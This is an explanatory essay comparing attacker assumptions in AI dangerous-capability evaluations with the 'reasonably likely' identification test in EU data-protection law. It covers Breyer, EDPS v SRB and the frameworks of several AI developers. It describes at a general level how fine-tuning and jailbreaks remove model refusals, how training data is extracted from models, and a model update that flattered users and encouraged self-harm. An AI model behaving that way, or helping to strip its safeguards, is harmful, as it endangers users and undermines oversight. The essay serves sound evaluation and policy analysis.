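# The reasonably likely attacker in dangerous capability evaluations and in data-protection law

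## What is being judged, and why does the assumed attacker matter?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could give someone substantial help towards severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Each test makes assumptions about what the would-be attacker already knows, how much money and time they have, and whether they can alter the model. The same model may be safe with one attacker and dangerous with another, so these assumptions can determine the result.

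European data-protection law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its rules do not apply to anonymous data, and data counts as anonymous only if no one has a realistic prospect of working out whom it describes. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide which attackers to consider and how much effort to assume they would make.

### Testing a model before release

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, describes the common testing methods, which differ in how closely they resemble a real attack. The least demanding method compares a new model's scores on standard question sets with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more demanding test checks whether the model can supply a bottleneck skill, meaning one whose absence stops most people from causing the harm. If novices fail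 to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory technique, for example, testers examine whether the model can provide it. The most realistic tests simulate a long stretch of the attack with harmless substitutes. One group of novices works with the model and another without it, and the gap between their results is the uplift, or how much the model improves their performance.

Models often do worse in a test than they could. A model may decline a request on ethical grounds, or submit an unchecked answer with most of its allotted resources unused. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or further training. The evaluation group METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures by how easily somebody could fix them. METR classes refusals as "spurious" failures, because a little extra training is likely to remove them,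 and tells testers to repair such failures or count the run as a success. Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea still counts against the model's score if honest attempts to fix it have failed. METR described these recommendations as informed guesses, since it had not yet run a full evaluation in this way.

The extra training is usually fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data or tasks. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Other people can use it to remove those refusals or to make the model better at something harmful, which is called malicious fine-tuning. Testers also do this to imitate an attacker. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models only for testing, because even poorly resourced people can get past an ordinary model's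 refusals.

The Forum says testers should decide how much of this work is enough by calibrating their effort to "what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve given their resources and available alternatives". This is sensible, but someone still has to decide who the relevant adversaries are.

Developers use capability thresholds to turn test scores into decisions. A developer specifies in advance a level of ability it would consider intolerable without further protection, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. If testing indicates that a model has reached that level, the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a new assessment of the remaining risk before release. The threshold is usually expressed in words rather than as a number, so experts must judge which test result corresponds to it. They may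 reason, for example, that a novice working with the model is still far less capable than a trained virologist, so lack of expertise remains a bottleneck. The Forum considers matching test results to thresholds one of the hardest parts of the process.

The evaluation assumes an attacker in two places. The threshold describes a person who receives the model's help, in this case someone with basic training. The elicitation effort represents a person who gets that help out of the model. These may be different people, so an evaluator who describes only one has not fully specified the test.

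### Models behind an interface and models anyone can download

How much a wrong verdict matters depends on how the developer releases the model. Many companies keep the model on their own computers and let customers use it through an interface. These companies can check who their customers are, filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. After outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version.

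An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI has released one, gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues recorded as having more than three million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work. Users can easily switch off filters that sit outside the model, and no one can monitor use centrally. Developers can also train a model to refuse requests, but Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most hope to make removing them hard enough. How hard it is depends on who the attacker is assumed to be.

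Open release has advantages, such as allowing independent safety research that outsiders could not do through a company's interface. It also leaves little room for correction, and developers have no agreed way to handle that. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of the field, found wide differences in safety practice and no commonly adopted standards. Closed models differ only in degree, because thieves can steal weights and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets customers make limited changes to a model they cannot download.

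### How the verdict flips

Whether a model crosses a danger threshold can depend on which attacker the developer assumes. In an invented example, a developer scores a model's usefulness for some dangerous task from 0 to 100, and its policy sets the threshold at 50. The model scores 20 as released, 45 after $100 of fine-tuning, and 60 after $1 million of fine-tuning.

All three measurements can be accurate. An evaluator who assumes that attackers will use the model unmodified, or spend $100 on it, reports that it is below the threshold, and the release goes ahead. An evaluator who assumes a $1 million attacker reports that it is above the threshold, and the release stops or waits for stronger protection. Their reports differ because they disagree about who will get hold of the model, not about the model itself.

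The example also shows why "use a realistic budget" is poor guidance without more detail. The score crosses 50 somewhere between $100 and $1 million, but the two tests don't show where. A great many people could pay $2,000 to reach that score, but few could pay $900,000. A cautious evaluator might refuse the release even at a score of 45, judging that five points is too small a margin for measurement error and better techniques that appear later.

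An attacker with $1 million might hire specialists instead of using the model. Evaluators use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what existing tools already make possible, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guide, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers only that kind of risk. But the money only has to be spent once. If one group pays for the fine-tuning and posts the altered weights online, everyone after it can download for free a model that scores 60. This is plausible, since Casper and colleagues report thousands of openly available text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

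### What an evaluator has to fix

Attackers differ in more than money. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, compares each attacker's resources, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access, to the rungs of a partly built ladder. A model adds some rungs, and harm becomes feasible when the ladder is tall enough. Instructions for enriching uranium are of little use to a person without centrifuges, but the same model may fill one of the last gaps for a state that already has engineers and a civilian nuclear industry.

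An attacker specification is the written statement of whom a test assumes as the misuser. It has to fix at least the following quantities.

| Quantity | What the evaluator must decide |
|---|---|
| Access | Does the attacker use the company's interface, a paid fine-tuning service, or the weights themselves? |
| Subject skill | How much biology, chemistry or hacking does the attacker know beforehand? |
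| Skill in altering models | Can the attacker only write prompts, or also follow a published fine-tuning recipe, or devise a new one? |
| Money and computing power | What can the attacker spend, and how many processors can they rent or own? |
| Data | Which texts, worked examples or experimental results can the attacker gather to train the model on? |
| Time | Does the attacker have a weekend or two years, and how many failed attempts can they afford? |
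| Helpers | Does the attacker work alone, hire people, or start from a model that somebody else has already altered? |

A good virologist may not know how to fine-tune a model, and a machine-learning engineer may have no laboratory experience. The term "sophisticated attacker" is therefore too vague to test against, because it doesn't specify which skill the evaluator means.

Even a fully specified attacker is hard to simulate. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may be unable to simulate the resources, time, infrastructure or niche expertise of a real attacker, and some simulations would be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. A tester with less skill or money than the attacker will tend to understate the danger. But a study of novices can make the task look easier than it is, because the organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal that a real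 attacker would have to find unaided.

### The legal counterpart

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, protects personal data. Korff (2025), a draft handbook for data-protection officers, gives the definition as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", meaning a human being rather than a company. A person can be identifiable without being named. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, gives the example of a street seen on camera. Many people there wear black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both, so the combination singles that person out.

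Organisations can pseudonymise data to use it with less risk to the people in it. They replace names with something like a code number and keep the means of reversing the change, such as a lookup table or secret key, separately. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) treated pseudonymised data as still personal, even where another party holds the key. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice took a more qualified view. Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes its ruling that such data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person", since pseudonymisation may effectively prevent some recipients from identifying anyone.

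The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which is data that does not relate to any identified or identifiable person. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, the answer may differ from one holder of the data to another. Re-identification means working out which person a nameless record belongs to.

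The best-known case dates from 1997, when Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, learned that medical records of Massachusetts state employees were about to circulate widely. The file had no names or addresses, but it included each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* recounts the sum she did in her head. Multiplying 365 birthdays, two sexes and about 78 years of life gives 56,940 combinations, but an average postal code holds only about 25,000 people, so many people must be the only one with their combination. For $20 she bought the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three facts alongside names. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Only one entry on the list and one medical record matched his details, so the record was his.

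Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argued that the Weld case did not prove that anyone with $20 could do the same to anyone. The voter list covered about 55 per cent of the city's population, so an unlisted man could have shared Weld's birthday and postal code. Using later census figures, Barth-Jones put the chance that Weld was the only man of his age there with that birthday at 62 per cent. On this account, the match was secure because Weld had collapsed in public, and newspapers had reported his hospital, his tests and his diagnosis. An attacker looking for an ordinary resident would not have had that information.

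The objection has force, but the danger remains. Sweeney later bought a file of hospital stays from Washington State for $50 and compared it with newspaper stories about accidents, assaults and illnesses. She matched 35 of 81 stories to a single record each, and an independent party confirmed every match. Most of the people in these stories were ordinary people who had been in a car crash, and anyone who had read about the crash knew enough to look them up. The two writers disagree mainly about what an attacker could be expected to know, which is the same sort of disagreement as the one over the $100 and the $1 million.

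In both fields, someone releases something they may be unable to recall, and its safety depends on what strangers do with it. Washington State tightened its rules after Sweeney's experiment, but rules for later sales do not recover the copies that earlier buyers hold, just as a developer cannot recover downloaded weights. Whoever decides on the release has to judge these strangers in advance, although their skills and budgets differ and they may help one another.

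The likeness makes it reasonable to look to the law for guidance, but the law's answers may not suit AI models. One difference is that identifying a patient completes the intrusion, whereas someone with good instructions for growing a virus still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The size of the harm may matter more. The EDPB guidelines require the chance of identification to be "insignificant", not zero. A one-in-ten-thousand chance that a stranger puts a name to a hospital record might well meet that standard, but few people would call the same chance that a model's release leads to a pandemic insignificant.

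## What does "means reasonably likely to be used" mean in data-protection law?

EU laws open with paragraphs called recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles that follow. A recital imposes no duty of its own, but judges use recitals to interpret the articles, and the line between personal and anonymous data depends on one. The 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR later replaced, covered information about an "identified or identifiable" person, and its Recital 26 explained "identifiable". *Breyer case of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2017) quotes the test, which requires an assessor to consider "all the means likely reasonably to be used" by the controller "or by any other person". The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

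In this sentence, "likely reasonably" narrows the law by excluding far-fetched methods. But "any other person" widens it, because the person who can make the identification doesn't have to be the one who holds the data. Most of the later disputes are about how to reconcile the two phrases.

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, keeps the test in its own Recital 26 with small changes. It replaces "any other person" with "another person" and gives singling out, meaning picking one individual out of a group, as an example of a means. It also adds that an assessor judging likelihood must consider "all objective factors", such as the cost of identification and the time it takes, in light of the technology available at the time and technological developments.

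The recital gives no figures for when a means becomes too slow or costly to be reasonably likely to be used. Regulators and judges have been trying to define that threshold for about twenty years, and a safety evaluator who has to pick a "realistic" fine-tuning budget faces the same problem.

### From "hypothetical" to "irreversible"

The early guidance, which did not bind the courts, came from the Article 29 Working Party, the committee of national regulators that the EDPB replaced in 2018. In Opinion 4/2007, the Working Party took the fairly relaxed view that a merely hypothetical possibility of singling somebody out does not make that person identifiable. It also stressed context, noting (in a passage Korff quotes) that a very common family name will not pick one person out of a whole country but will probably identify a pupil in a classroom.

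The Working Party's 2007 opinion listed more factors than the GDPR's recital later did. Besides the cost of identification, the Working Party wanted assessors to consider the purpose of the processing, the advantage the controller expected from it, the risk of leaks and technical failures, and the interests at stake for the individuals. Considering those interests makes the severity of the harm part of the test, so a regulator could require more certainty that people can't be identified from a file of HIV results than from a file of shoe sizes. The GDPR's recital names only cost, time and technology, although the words "such as" leave room for other factors.

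Seven years later, the Working Party sounded much stricter in Opinion 05/2014, on anonymisation techniques. It described anonymisation as processing that irreversibly prevents identification, and wanted the result to be as permanent as erasure, so far as current technology allows. National Law Review's *European Regulators Set Out Data Anonymization Standards* quotes the standard that an effective solution "prevents all parties from singling out an individual in a dataset". It also had to prevent anyone from linking two records about the same person or inferring information from the dataset. If a company kept its original records and gave a partner a copy without the names, the Working Party considered the copy personal data, because the originals still existed.

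Scholars objected that this was not the test in the legislation. According to *They who must not be identified*, an article on where personal data ends under the GDPR, regulators' interpretations "conflict with this legislative text". Under the recital, anonymity depends on how likely it is that someone could be identified, while a test of irreversibility requires that identification be impossible. Data detailed enough for useful research nearly always leaves some chance that somebody could recognise a person in it with enough effort. If any such chance stops data from counting as anonymous, a hospital that cuts the risk from one in ten to one in a million gains nothing in law.

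The Working Party had reason to be cautious, because datasets multiply, matching techniques improve, and nobody can take back a published file. It conceded in the same opinion that anonymised data can carry residual risks, which is hard to reconcile with its talk of erasure. But the critics were right about the text, since legislators who wanted irreversibility would have had no reason to mention cost.

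### Identifiable by whom?

Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its patients' records and sends them to a laboratory that cannot get the hospital's list matching codes to names. On the absolute approach, the records are personal data for the laboratory too, because someone can identify the patients. On the relative approach, they are personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the laboratory.

The best argument for the absolute approach is that it keeps the records under the law wherever they go. If the law did not apply to the laboratory, the laboratory could publish the records or sell them abroad, and a buyer who holds other information about the same patients might be able to name them. The absolute approach also spares regulators from having to find out what each holder knows and which databases it could buy.

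Supporters of the relative approach reply that the absolute approach makes half the recital redundant. If the existence of the hospital's list were enough to make the laboratory's data personal, the cost and time of identification would not matter. The laboratory would also have duties it could not perform, such as informing patients it cannot identify.

Purtova (2018) argued in *The law of everything* that, given regulators' guidance and the Court's rulings, nearly all information could plausibly soon count as personal data. The law's demanding duties would then apply so widely that nobody could comply with them.

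Each side can rely on a phrase in the recital, so the wording alone does not settle the dispute. The Court of Justice has addressed it in two main cases.

### *Breyer*: a route that exists is a route that counts

Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy activist, visited several websites of German federal institutions. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Breyer* (2016), most of these sites logged each visit, including the page, any search terms, the time and the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet). The institutions wanted the logs to help stop cyberattacks and prosecute the attackers. Breyer sued to stop them from storing his IP address after each visit.

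His address was "dynamic", meaning it changed with each new connection. The websites could not identify him from the address, but his internet provider could, because it recorded which customer had which address and when. So the German Federal Court of Justice asked whether the address was personal data for the websites when only a third party had the information needed to identify him.

Zuiderveen Borgesius sets out the steps in the Court of Justice's answer. The Directive covered people who can be identified "indirectly", so the address did not have to reveal Breyer's name by itself. The identifying information did not all have to be "in the hands of one person" either. But the existence of the two pieces was not enough, because the Court still had to decide whether combining them was a means likely reasonably to be used.

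The Court then gave the standard that later cases repeat. A means is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits the identification, or if identification is practically impossible because it would take a disproportionate effort in time, cost and labour, "so that the risk of identification appears in reality to be insignificant". After a cyberattack, German website operators could go to the authorities, who could obtain the customer's name from the internet provider in order to prosecute. Breyer's IP address was therefore personal data for a website operator that could use this legal route, provided the German court confirmed that it existed.

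The judges were satisfied that this route was lawful and open. They did not estimate how often website operators use it, or how likely anyone was to use it against Breyer, who had not attacked anyone. In practice, "reasonably likely to be used" came close to meaning "available without unreasonable effort". An AI safety evaluator who copied *Breyer* would ask what an attacker could do with proportionate effort, and would spend little time guessing how many people would want to do it.

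Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the Court favoured the absolute approach, which German lawyers call "objective", because it counted information held by somebody else. The ruling can also be read differently, because the Court described the address as personal data "in relation to that provider", and only where that provider had legal means to learn the name. If information held by a third party had been sufficient, the Court could have decided the question without considering the German legal channels. Both readings reappeared nine years later in *EDPS v SRB*, where each side cited *Breyer* in support.

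### *EDPS v SRB*: different answers for different holders

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In June 2017 it took over Banco Popular Español, cancelled or converted the bank's shares and some of its debt, and arranged its sale. The SRB later had to decide whether the former shareholders and creditors deserved compensation, and invited them to comment. They had to prove who they were before receiving a personal link to an online form.

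*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB) shared with the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. The SRB received 23,822 comments from 2,855 people and gave each comment a random 33-digit code. It removed duplicates, sorted the rest by theme, and sent 1,104 comments to Deloitte. Deloitte saw the comments and their codes, but only the SRB could connect a code with a name.

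Some participants complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the regulator for EU institutions, agreed. The SRB replied that it had nothing to disclose, since the comments were anonymous once they reached Deloitte. The General Court, the lower court, annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023. On appeal, the EDPB supported the EDPS and the European Commission supported the SRB. The case fell under a separate data-protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data in the same way as the GDPR's.

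The EDPS asked the judges to adopt something very close to the absolute approach. He argued that pseudonymised data is always personal data because the information needed to reverse it exists somewhere. The Court of Justice of the EU refused, reasoning that this would leave the recital's language about cost, time and available technology with no practical effect. The comments could be anonymous for Deloitte only if Deloitte could not undo the SRB's protective measures while the comments were under its control. The measures would also have to actually stop Deloitte from identifying who wrote the comments in other ways, such as by checking them against other information.

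The EDPS had warned that this would let data fall outside the law. The Court responded by assessing each later transfer separately. If Deloitte, or anyone else, passes the comments on, and "it cannot be ruled out" that the new recipients have reasonable means of identifying who wrote them, the data is personal for that transfer and for whatever those recipients do with it. The Court took this from *Scania*, an earlier case about vehicle data, in which data that looked impersonal became personal when it reached people who could connect it to an owner.

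This largely answers the best argument for the absolute approach. It also means that the approaches differ less as the audience grows. When an agency sends a file to one consultancy under controlled access, it can consider what that consultancy knows and can do. But if someone publishes a file, or releases a model's weights openly, anyone may later receive it, so the assessor has to consider the most capable recipients.

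The SRB still lost on the point that had started the dispute. The duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when an organisation collects the data, because people need this information to decide whether to hand the data over. The Court held that only the controller's perspective at that time matters for this duty. The SRB could identify every author, so it should have named Deloitte as a possible recipient. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

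The Court of Justice also corrected the General Court on a smaller matter. The regulator had no need to analyse each comment's purpose and effects, because a personal opinion is so closely tied to the person who holds it that it relates to that person. The Court set the 2023 judgment aside and sent the case back because the SRB's other complaint, about good administration, was still undecided.

The relative approach therefore applies in principle, with two large exceptions. A controller that can identify people keeps its own duties towards them, and a holder must consider what later recipients might do with the data. The relevant attacker depends on which legal duty is in dispute and who will get the data.

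### The regulators' new standard

The EDPB adopted its Guidelines 02/2026 on 7 July 2026, ten months after the judgment, to replace the 2014 opinion. The Board may still change them after the public consultation, and courts can overrule even the final version because it is regulators' guidance. An organisation that judged its data anonymous under the 2014 opinion does not have to redo its assessment, although the Board recommends periodic checks.

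The Board has dropped the comparison with erasure. Identification now means distinguishing a person from others in a way that allows them to be treated differently, and data is anonymous if the likelihood of this is insignificant, even if not zero. The Board also allows organisations to keep the original data. For example, a hospital can keep its patient files and still give a research institute data that is anonymous for the institute. The Working Party would not have accepted this in 2014.

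To decide whether somebody is likely to use a particular means, the Board tells assessors to consider all objective factors, including:

- the properties of the data, such as how unique, accurate and precise the records are
- the context of the release, including any effective and permanent limits on access
- the additional information that would make identification possible, and how easily someone could get it
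- the money and time needed to obtain that information
- the technology available at the time, and developments that are reasonably foreseeable

The 2014 criteria still apply, but less strictly. An assessor checks whether one person's record is unique, whether someone could link it to another dataset, and whether someone could infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. If none of these is true, the data is anonymous. If any is true, the data needs a closer look, because that alone does not prove that anyone can be identified. For example, a record may be unique in a table even though no reader can tell whom it describes.

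Cost matters less in this scheme than the recital might suggest. The Board thinks that most known re-identification techniques need few resources and run in reasonable time on ordinary hardware, and that people can rent computing power for the heavier ones fairly cheaply. It expects AI agents to lower the cost further. The largest expense is usually finding the additional information, especially if it is scattered or hard to get at, and an estimate of an attacker's budget based only on the price of computing would leave that out.

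"Insignificant" also applies to each person in the dataset separately, so a technique counts as successful even if it works against only one of them. But the attacker has to know that it worked. In one of the Board's examples, somebody uses a company's data to estimate salaries and gets one employee's salary right, but has identified nobody because they can't tell which estimate is correct.

The Board does not say what probability is insignificant. It lists factors for assessors to consider but doesn't weight them, so two careful people could disagree about the same file. Assessors may either examine each party's own abilities or ignore the differences between parties. The Board also gives advice on attackers who break the law or seem to lack a motive.

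### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, while the regulators were drafting their guidelines, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. One amendment would have added to the GDPR's definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person using the means it is reasonably likely to use. The information would also not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person.

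The Commission could fairly present the first part as a summary of *EDPS v SRB*, in which it had supported the winning argument. The second part is harder to reconcile with the judgment. The Court had relied on later recipients to answer the complaint that data would fall outside the law, and had said that data passed to people able to identify someone becomes indirectly personal for the controller that passes it on. Under the Commission's wording, a company could hold detailed records without names, treat them as anonymous, and sell them to a buyer that it knew could match them to real people. The seller could then argue that it had no duties under the GDPR, although the buyer would.

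The EDPB and the EDPS objected to the change in a joint opinion. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that they were worried about its effect on pseudonymised data, and that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that more than 130 civil society groups and unions warned that the wider package would be the EU's largest rollback of digital rights.

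National governments had also opposed the new definition since February 2026, according to White. On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Business groups were disappointed, and the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv) said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

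The European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and the three institutions cannot begin their final negotiations until it does. Its members have many amendments to consider, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 of them. The package remains a proposal in December 2026, so the GDPR's current definition applies. The Council opposes the Commission's version, so it looks unlikely to survive intact, but the Parliament could still restore some of it.

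### When the data is an AI model

A company that publishes an AI model's weights may be publishing personal data if a user can get a real person's address or medical history out of the model. The weights are a long list of numbers, and no row in the list belongs to a particular person, but a user may be able to extract such details because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

In December 2024, the EDPB answered a request from the Irish regulator with Opinion 28/2024. The Board said that models trained on personal data cannot all be treated as anonymous, and told regulators to examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data. The first is the likelihood that someone extracts personal data directly from the model, including by statistical methods. The second is the likelihood that the model outputs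 personal data in response to queries, whether or not the user was looking for it.

For both, assessors have to consider all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. The Board says that "another person" includes people who obtain the model without the developer intending it. Some models fail without any testing because they are meant to reproduce personal data, for example a model fine-tuned on recordings of one woman's voice to imitate her.

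For other models, the Board expects evidence, much of which has to come from attacking the model. Regulators should look at how often, how widely and how well the developer tested it. The Board named several known attacks that testing should cover.

| Attack | What the tester tries to do |
|---|---|
| Membership inference | Find out whether a particular person's data was in the training set |
| Attribute inference | Work out an unknown fact about a person, such as an illness, from facts already known |
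| Regurgitation and exfiltration | Get the model to reproduce training data, by accident or by design |
| Model inversion | Work backwards from the model's behaviour to the data behind it, such as a face from a face-recognition model |
| Reconstruction | Rebuild all or part of the original training records |

The Board cautioned that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. The Board also looks at how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether the training method limited memorisation, and whether the developer documented all of this. A developer with poor records can fail to show that its model is anonymous even if the model would have passed the tests.

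How much testing is needed depends on who can reach the model. The Board contrasted a model that only a company's employees can use with one open to the public, where an unknown number of people can try an unknown range of methods. The wider the release, the more capable the attacker that the developer has to assume. The judgment in *EDPS v SRB* used the same reasoning nine months later.

In July 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, published guidance that turns the opinion into practical steps. A developer that trained a model on personal data should analyse whether the GDPR applies to the model and document the analysis. The first step is to check for warning signs of memorisation, such as a model that is large relative to its training data, repeated or unusual records in that data, or overfitting. If memorisation is a real possibility, the developer should test whether attacks on the model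 can recover personal data. The developer may treat the model as anonymous only if the likelihood of recovery is insignificant.

A model may correctly predict that John Smith has diabetes without leaking anything about him, because he fits a pattern that holds for millions of people. The EDPB's 2026 guidelines contain a test for whether a prediction reveals something about a particular person. The EDPB wrote it for anonymised data in general, but it suits models well. The test compares the model A(D), trained on the full dataset D, with a second model A(D′), trained on the same data with everything about John Smith removed. If both models predict his diabetes equally well, the prediction comes from general patterns. If only A(D) can predict it, the prediction relied on his own record, and the model has revealed something about him.

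Retraining a large model without one person's record is rarely affordable. The Board prefers to trace how the inference arose, if that is possible. Where neither method will work, it accepts evidence that someone could have drawn the same conclusion from general knowledge. Comparing what can be inferred with and without the record resembles the way safety evaluators measure marginal risk.

The CNIL gives developers another option if a model has memorised personal data. They can build the model into a system with strong protections, such as output filters and access limits, and show that users of the system are not reasonably likely to extract the data. The system can then fall outside the GDPR even though the model inside it does not. A company that publishes its weights cannot rely on filters that users can remove, so it has to show that attackers are not reasonably likely to extract personal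 data from the weights themselves.

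## What attacker do safety frameworks and evaluators assume now?

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out their capability thresholds and what they will do when a model reaches one. The EU and the US government have added guidance on how to test models. The usual standard is a "realistic" attacker or similar, and, as in Recital 26, it is rarely defined with figures.

### How Anthropic's wording has changed

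Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has revised its framework eight times since September 2023. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's early testing method included using 1 per cent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. In October 2024 it replaced these figures with more general requirements, including one to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", after finding that specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

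An assumed attacker budget is easier for outsiders to check if it is set as a percentage of the developer's compute. But that budget then grows every time the developer trains a bigger model, whether or not real attackers have more to spend. Matching the budget to a real attacker's is a better principle, provided someone decides what that attacker would spend.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which applied until February 2026, required the company to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold in order to keep it under lighter protections. Under Section 3.2, testers received "enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers", and the model passed if they could not get sufficiently useful results from it.

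The word "extrapolate" allowed testers to spend less than an attacker would, as long as they spent enough to estimate what the attacker's larger budget would buy. This keeps testing affordable, but it assumes that results improve predictably with spending. In the invented example from the first section, a tester who stopped at $1,000 of fine-tuning would have had to guess whether the score crossed the threshold, and at what level of spending.

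In version 2.2, Anthropic was more definite about method. Testers had to assume that attackers might steal the weights or find jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), so they had to test models without the safety training that could hide a dangerous ability. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from fine-tuning, expert prompting and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible.

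The closest thing to a description of this attacker is a footnote from Anthropic, which wanted to rule out danger from "widely accessible" improvements. It defined these as improvements available to "a moderately resourced group", meaning one that does not set up large amounts of custom infrastructure or use confidential information. This definition excludes an attacker who builds a data centre, but it doesn't help a tester choose between a budget of $10,000 and one of $1 million.

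Other parts of the same policy described different people. The lower weapons threshold concerned help for someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and the higher one concerned state programmes with expert teams. The policy gave much more detail about the attackers who might steal Anthropic's model weights. Its stronger security standard covered activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded state programmes that target the company specifically, along with about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic had established security guidance to draw on for this list, but it gave no comparable list of the people who might fine-tune a model.

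Under a separate test in the policy, the safeguards on a released model had to hold against "threat actors with realistic access levels and resources". Anthropic chose not to specify how many hours the testers should spend or what would count as a failure. It said that this test might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a model with public weights, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

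Evaluations can also fall short of a written standard. Anthropic (2026), in its published history of the policy, acknowledges that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N (taking several answers and keeping the best) and asking the model to reason step by step. An attacker needs very little money or skill for either. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models, and said it had begun tracking such gaps.

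### What version 3 dropped and what it added

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no elicitation requirement. Anthropic no longer promises to give testers enough resources to extrapolate to a realistic attacker, or to carry out a minimum amount of fine-tuning. Instead, it promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence on what its models can do and its reasoning about the danger. It says it will put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

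This has some merit, because a company can follow a fixed procedure and still miss the danger, and a reasoned argument can use better methods as they appear. But the old clause already let testers choose their methods. It set only a low minimum, and outsiders could hold the company to it. Readers of a Risk Report can still object that the testing was too weak, but they can no longer point to a broken promise in the policy.

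The lower weapons threshold, now limited to chemical and biological weapons, still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher one has changed a good deal. It now covers models that a well-resourced team could use to develop and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic's example is "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. Anthropic says it is interested in teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors.

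This is an unusually concrete description of an attacker for a safety framework, and it attaches a rough budget to "realistic". But it describes the people who receive the model's help, and doesn't specify how hard testers should work to draw that help out. A team with millions of dollars could presumably pay for some fine-tuning if it obtained the weights. The policy's recommendations on protective measures do mention stolen and modified models, but they are meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. They also don't require testers to fine-tune anything.

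### The other frameworks

Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, testers should approximate the high end of what people trying to misuse the model could be expected to get out of it, using a version that almost never refuses. This is more demanding than the word "realistic" suggests, since a realistic attacker might be a typical one and the high end means the better attackers among those expected. The testers' effort should also match the kind of access people will have, for example by including fine-tuning if OpenAI is going to release the weights. The framework's thresholds distinguish novices with basic relevant training, who might make a known biological or chemical threat, from experts who might develop a new one.

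Google DeepMind describes its attacker mainly by resources. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the first threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons concerns help for actors with low to medium resources. The company aims to test models with scaffolding and other additions so that the results also cover systems people are likely to build with the models. The level of effort in testing therefore depends on the model's likely uses, not on a particular attacker's budget.

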